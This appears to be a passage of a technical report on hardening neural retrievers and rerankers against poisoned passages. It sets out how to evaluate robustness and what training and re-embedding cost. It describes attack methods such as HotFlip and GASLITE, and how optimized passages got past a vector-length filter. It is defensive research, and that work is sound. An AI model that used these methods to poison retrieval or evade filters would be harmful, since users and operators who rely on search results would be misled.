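1. Attack the final weights directly, starting from scratch. If the system also has a filter, build the filter into the attack's objective.
2. Increase the budget until the success rate levels off. Vary the number of steps, the number of versions kept, the number of variants and the number of poisoned passages separately, since a search can be long and still too narrow.
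3. Run at least one gradient-guided attack, one that uses only scores, and one that writes fluent text. Repeat each with several random seeds.
4. Try the poisoned passages that worked on the untrained model as well. If they succeed where the new attack fails, something is wrong with the new attack.
5. Keep some queries and at least one family of attacks out of both training and tuning.
6. Report the success rate at every budget, and otherwise record the same items as for the untrained model.

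Optimizing an attack to evade a filter can change how effective the filter appears. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than any genuine passage's. It caught the standard GASLITE passages built against the fine-tuned Contriever. They then penalized long vectors during the search, and the new passages got past the filter and into the top ten for 9.6% of queries. The rate was far higher without the filter, so the filter did help, but testing it only on the standard passages would have made it look nearly perfect.

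A success rate can level off because the optimizer is stuck, even if stronger attacks are possible. For dense retrievers, Ben-Tov and Sharif provide a useful reference point. They assume that the attacker has found a text whose vector exactly matches the average vector of the target queries, and count how often that vector would reach the top ten. This isn't a strict upper limit, since another vector might do slightly better. In attacks on a topic, GASLITE achieved most of this reference success rate on ordinary retrievers.

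Attacks on a hardened retriever might level off far below the ideal, either because no text produces the ideal vector any more, which is what the developer wants, or because the optimizer can't find the text that does. A second optimizer that works differently can help to distinguish these cases. If both stop at about the same level, the developer has more reason to trust the result.

The test is also uninformative if every attack succeeds, as HotFlip's do against the hardened retrievers. The developer then needs a harder task, such as building the attack from half of a topic's queries and measuring success on the other half, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did.

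A tester can get much of the curve in the last step from one run of 512 steps by recording the step at which each attack succeeds, which gives the success rate for every lower limit. Only changes to the search width require separate runs. The tester should also report the median number of steps, which doesn't depend on how failed attacks are counted as long as more than half succeed. With 291 attempts, a success rate near 78% has a margin of error of about five points, and more if passages for the same query tend to succeed or fail together, so a rise smaller than that between two budgets may be noise. The rise from 9% to 78% in the opening comparison is far outside that margin, and a developer who saw it should keep increasing the budget before reporting a final figure.

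## Counting the cost of training

Hardening a ranker takes compute to make adversarial passages, run the network more often in each training step, find the right training strength, and put the new model into service. Making the passages needs anywhere from almost no compute to thousands of GPU hours, depending on the attack. Putting the model into service needs negligible compute for a reranker, but for a large dense retriever it can need more than all the other steps.

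The dollar amounts below assume $3 per GPU hour. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a paper on web-scale retrieval, uses this rate for an Nvidia H200. Older and smaller GPUs usually rent for less, so most of these amounts are probably too high.

### Making the passages

Li, Lupart and colleagues trained on 7,000 adversarial passages. The table shows how long each of three generators would take to produce that many, if each passage occupies one GPU.

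| Generator | GPU | Time per passage | 7,000 passages | At $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space generator | L4 | 120 seconds | 233 hours | $700 |
| HotFlip, accelerated | L4 | 512 seconds | about 1,000 hours | $3,000 |
| HotFlip, original code | H100 | 2 hours | 14,000 hours | $42,000 |

The two-hour figure comes from Zhuang and colleagues, although Li, Lupart and colleagues cite it as the time on an A100 GPU. Their own server has eight L4 GPUs, so it could finish the 233 hours of work in a little over a day.

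The time per passage depends heavily on the number of search steps. The accelerated HotFlip took 15 minutes on an L40 when Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas ran it for 5,000 steps, and 512 seconds on the L4 with 3,000 steps, or about 0.18 seconds per step in both cases. A developer can save time by stopping earlier, but will get weaker passages. HotFlip's average time also varied with the text, from 137 seconds on Quora questions to 770 on financial posts.

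The embedding-space generator also needs a reconstruction model for each retriever before it can generate any passages. Li, Lupart and colleagues trained theirs from BERT-large with five passes over the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. Adversarial training changes the retriever's token vectors, so a developer who wants new passages halfway through would probably have to retrain the reconstruction model.

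PIAT used far more passages: ten for each of 100,000 queries, or one million. Generating them at 120 seconds each would take about 33,000 GPU hours, almost four years on one GPU. This estimate is only illustrative, because PIAT uses a synonym attack whose speed may be quite different. Liu and colleagues generated passages for only a tenth of the training queries because of the overhead, and they list slow generation as a limitation of their method.

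Passages written by a language model need no gradient search. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that search the web, reports 2,690 tokens per query for the method that uses the most and about 870 for the one that uses the fewest. At the higher figure, 7,000 passages would take 19 million tokens and a million would take 2.7 billion.

Tamber and colleagues avoid most of this work by making one quick edit to each passage during training. A batch holds 128 queries with eight passages each, so seven training steps produce more edited passages than the 7,000 in the stored set. But each edited passage is a much weaker attack, and the editing adds work to each training step.

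### Extra passes in each training step

An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to calculate the scores and backward once to calculate the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, since it calculates gradients for both the intermediate values and the weights. If a forward pass over the batch takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary step takes about 3.

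One-step PGD needs three rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass. The first trains on the clean text, the second finds the perturbation, and the third trains on the perturbed embeddings. The second round doesn't need gradients for the weights, so it counts as two forward passes if the code skips those gradients and three if it doesn't. One-step HotFlip uses the same three rounds but swaps a token instead of perturbing the embeddings.

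| Training method | Forward and backward passes | Cost per step | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 each | 3 | 1 |
| Rudimentary edits or injection | 2 each | 6 | 2 |
| One-step PGD | 3 each | 8–9 | 2.7–3 |
| One-step HotFlip | 3 each | 8–9 | 2.7–3 |
| Combined | 4⅓–5 each | 12–15 | 3.9–5 |

These counts hold if no round reuses another's results and HotFlip makes the swap its gradient ranks highest without testing others. If it tested 16 candidates first, a HotFlip step would take about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. The lower figure for combined training applies if the code computes HotFlip gradients only for the third of passages that receive a HotFlip swap, and the higher figure applies if it computes them for the whole batch.

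Tamber and colleagues report the total training time they measured for combined training, their most expensive method. The BERT-base retriever took about 20 hours on one H100. The 0.6-billion-parameter reranker took about 40 hours on four H100s, or 160 GPU hours. At $3 per GPU hour, the retriever would cost about $60 to train and the reranker about $480.

Without matching times for ordinary training, the overhead has to be estimated. If combined training takes 3.9 to 5 times as much GPU time, ordinary training would have taken four or five GPU hours for the retriever and 32 to 41 for the reranker. The protection would then have required about 15 extra GPU hours for the retriever and 120 to 130 for the reranker.

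Real overheads may be smaller than pass counts suggest. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that one-step embedding perturbation adds about 66% to the computation needed to train models that read both text and images, and reports a much smaller increase in measured time. However, the calculation omits the gradient that produces the perturbation, and it seems to count the backward pass over clean and perturbed inputs as if it covered only one of them. Correcting both omissions would bring the estimate close to the one in the table.

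Model size also predicts total GPU hours poorly. A reward model with 3 billion parameters took 36 GPU hours with the combined recipe, less than a quarter of the reranker's time, presumably because it trained on far less text.

### Tuning and testing

The final run takes a small part of the GPU time needed to develop a recipe. For each kind of model, Tamber and colleagues trained five methods at three strengths, for a total of 15 runs. They also tried five learning rates for the retriever and four for the reranker. With the pass counts above, these runs and one combined run take roughly 200 H100 hours for the retriever and 1,600 for the reranker, about ten times as many as the combined run alone. The true totals are probably higher, because they must have tried other strengths to find the best one.

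A developer who adopts the recipe can skip some of this, including the three paraphrase runs. Tuning on a small model first may save more. Tamber and colleagues tuned the strengths on a 3-billion-parameter reward model and reused them for an 8-billion-parameter one. Chatbots trained with the larger model beat those trained with an ordinary reward model in pairwise comparisons. The 3-billion and 8-billion models both come from the Llama 3 family and use the same loss, so this doesn't show that strengths carry over between a retriever and a reranker.

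Another option is to adjust the strength automatically. Liu and colleagues do this in their scaling study by steering the ratio of the ordinary loss to the robustness loss toward a target. If the ordinary loss is 0.9 and the robustness loss is 0.3, the ratio is 3, which is too high for a target of 2, so the weight on robustness falls by 0.1. But they derive the target from a curve fitted to many trained models, so a developer with a new kind of model would still need some trial runs.

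Testing can take about as much compute as training. HotFlip needed a day of H100 time to attack each 3-billion-parameter reward model, two thirds of what combined training took, and it was only one of several attacks.

A robust model also takes more computation to test, because each search runs until it succeeds or reaches the limit. Based on the average step counts, the three editing attacks scored about 8 million candidates against the untrained retriever and 17 million against the combined one. For the reranker, the number rose from 20 million to 40 million.

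Tests on unseen queries need their own passages. Generating 50 HotFlip passages for each of five random seeds takes about 63 hours on an L40 for one retriever and one dataset, at 15 minutes per passage. Attacks that use a language model to adapt to the target also take a lot of compute. The 15 main runs in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* took 345 hours and 1.48 billion tokens, or about 23 hours and 100 million tokens per run.

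### Putting the new model into service

A reranker has no stored vectors, so the operator can use the new weights immediately. A dense retriever's stored vectors came from the old weights, so the operator has to re-encode every passage with the new model before switching to it. With either model, each query takes as much compute as before, since adversarial training doesn't make the network larger.

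*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that an operator can't mix vectors from even two versions of the same model in one database. The paper reports that embedding the 138 million documents of MS MARCO v2 took more than ten hours on eight H200s. That is about 80 GPU hours, or $240, though the paper calls the cost prohibitive. At the same speed, a billion documents would take three days and about $1,700. That seems affordable once or twice a year, but this estimate excludes rebuilding the search index and checking the new system.

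Larger retrievers take much longer to process a collection. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) measured 937 documents per second for SBERT, a small model, and 13 per second for two retrievers built on the language model Mistral. At those speeds, SBERT would process the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO in 2.6 hours, and a Mistral-based retriever would take almost eight days. The 138 million documents would take the Mistral-based retriever about four months on the same hardware. These figures are rough because passage lengths differ between collections.

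An operator without a data-center GPU will notice the computing time much sooner. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) estimates that embedding 171,000 abstracts on a workstation's processor takes 71 minutes with a small BGE model and 9.7 hours with a large one.

Several methods let an operator postpone re-embedding the passages. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trains a small layer that converts the new model's query vectors into the old model's space, so the operator can keep using the old passage vectors. This method keeps 95% to 99% of the recall of full re-embedding and cuts the computation more than a hundredfold. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) describes related methods that train the new model, or an adapter on top of it, to work with the old vectors.

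These shortcuts suit ordinary upgrades but would probably undo much of the benefit of adversarial training. A poisoned passage succeeds because the old model gave it a vector close to those of many queries. If the operator keeps that vector and maps new queries to where the old model would have put them, the passage still ranks highly. Training only the query encoder has a similar problem. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) concludes that, in a complete migration, reusing an old index only delays re-embedding. That delay is harder to accept in a security upgrade.

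As a side benefit, re-embedding will disable most poisoned passages built for the old weights, at least until an attacker builds new ones.

Training and re-embedding times affect how often a developer can retrain as attacks change. With a small retriever and a collection the size of MS MARCO, re-embedding adds a few hours to a 20-hour training run, so frequent updates are feasible. With a Mistral-sized retriever and 138 million documents, embedding would take far longer than training. An operator who runs both a retriever and a reranker could retrain the reranker whenever a new attack appears and leave the retriever until its next planned upgrade. However, the reranker can only push poisoned passages down the list. It can't recover relevant passages that they have crowded out of the retriever's results.

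### Larger models

The cost of training rankers with billions of parameters has to be extrapolated from the measured times. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter ranker would take 1,500 to 2,100 H100 hours on the same data, or $4,400 to $6,400. A company that trains its own retrievers can afford that, but repeating the whole tuning process at that size would cost about ten times as much.

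The larger model would not necessarily be more robust. Among Qwen3 retrievers without adversarial training, larger models did resist both typos and poisoning better. Li and colleagues found that misspelled queries lowered nDCG@10 on Natural Questions by 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter retriever and 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. But when Tamber and colleagues tested a family of reward models, inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often.

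The only scaling study with adversarial training covers BERT retrievers of up to about 80 million parameters. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss under a synonym attack with

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{694{,}000}{N}\right)^{1.14} + 0.22$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer. At 82 million parameters, the first term is only 0.004, so an even larger model would gain almost nothing. A second formula, for the number of training examples, leaves more room for improvement. It predicts that going from 240,000 to 480,000 examples lowers the loss from 0.099 to 0.086.

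These formulas are unreliable. They should predict about the same loss for the largest model trained on nearly all the data, but one gives 0.22 and the other 0.09. Liu and colleagues also estimate that improving both robustness and ordinary search by 10% over a 7-billion-parameter retriever would take a model with 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. That model would be about 2,000 times larger than any they trained, so the estimate is weak guidance for a budget.

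Their finding that robustness depends more on data than on model size is more useful, because the price of an adversarial example varies widely with the method used to generate it. They budget $0.60 for each training example, whether a person labels it or a program generates it. At $3 per hour, that buys 12 minutes of GPU time, which is enough to produce six passages with the embedding-space generator but only a tenth of one with the original HotFlip code.
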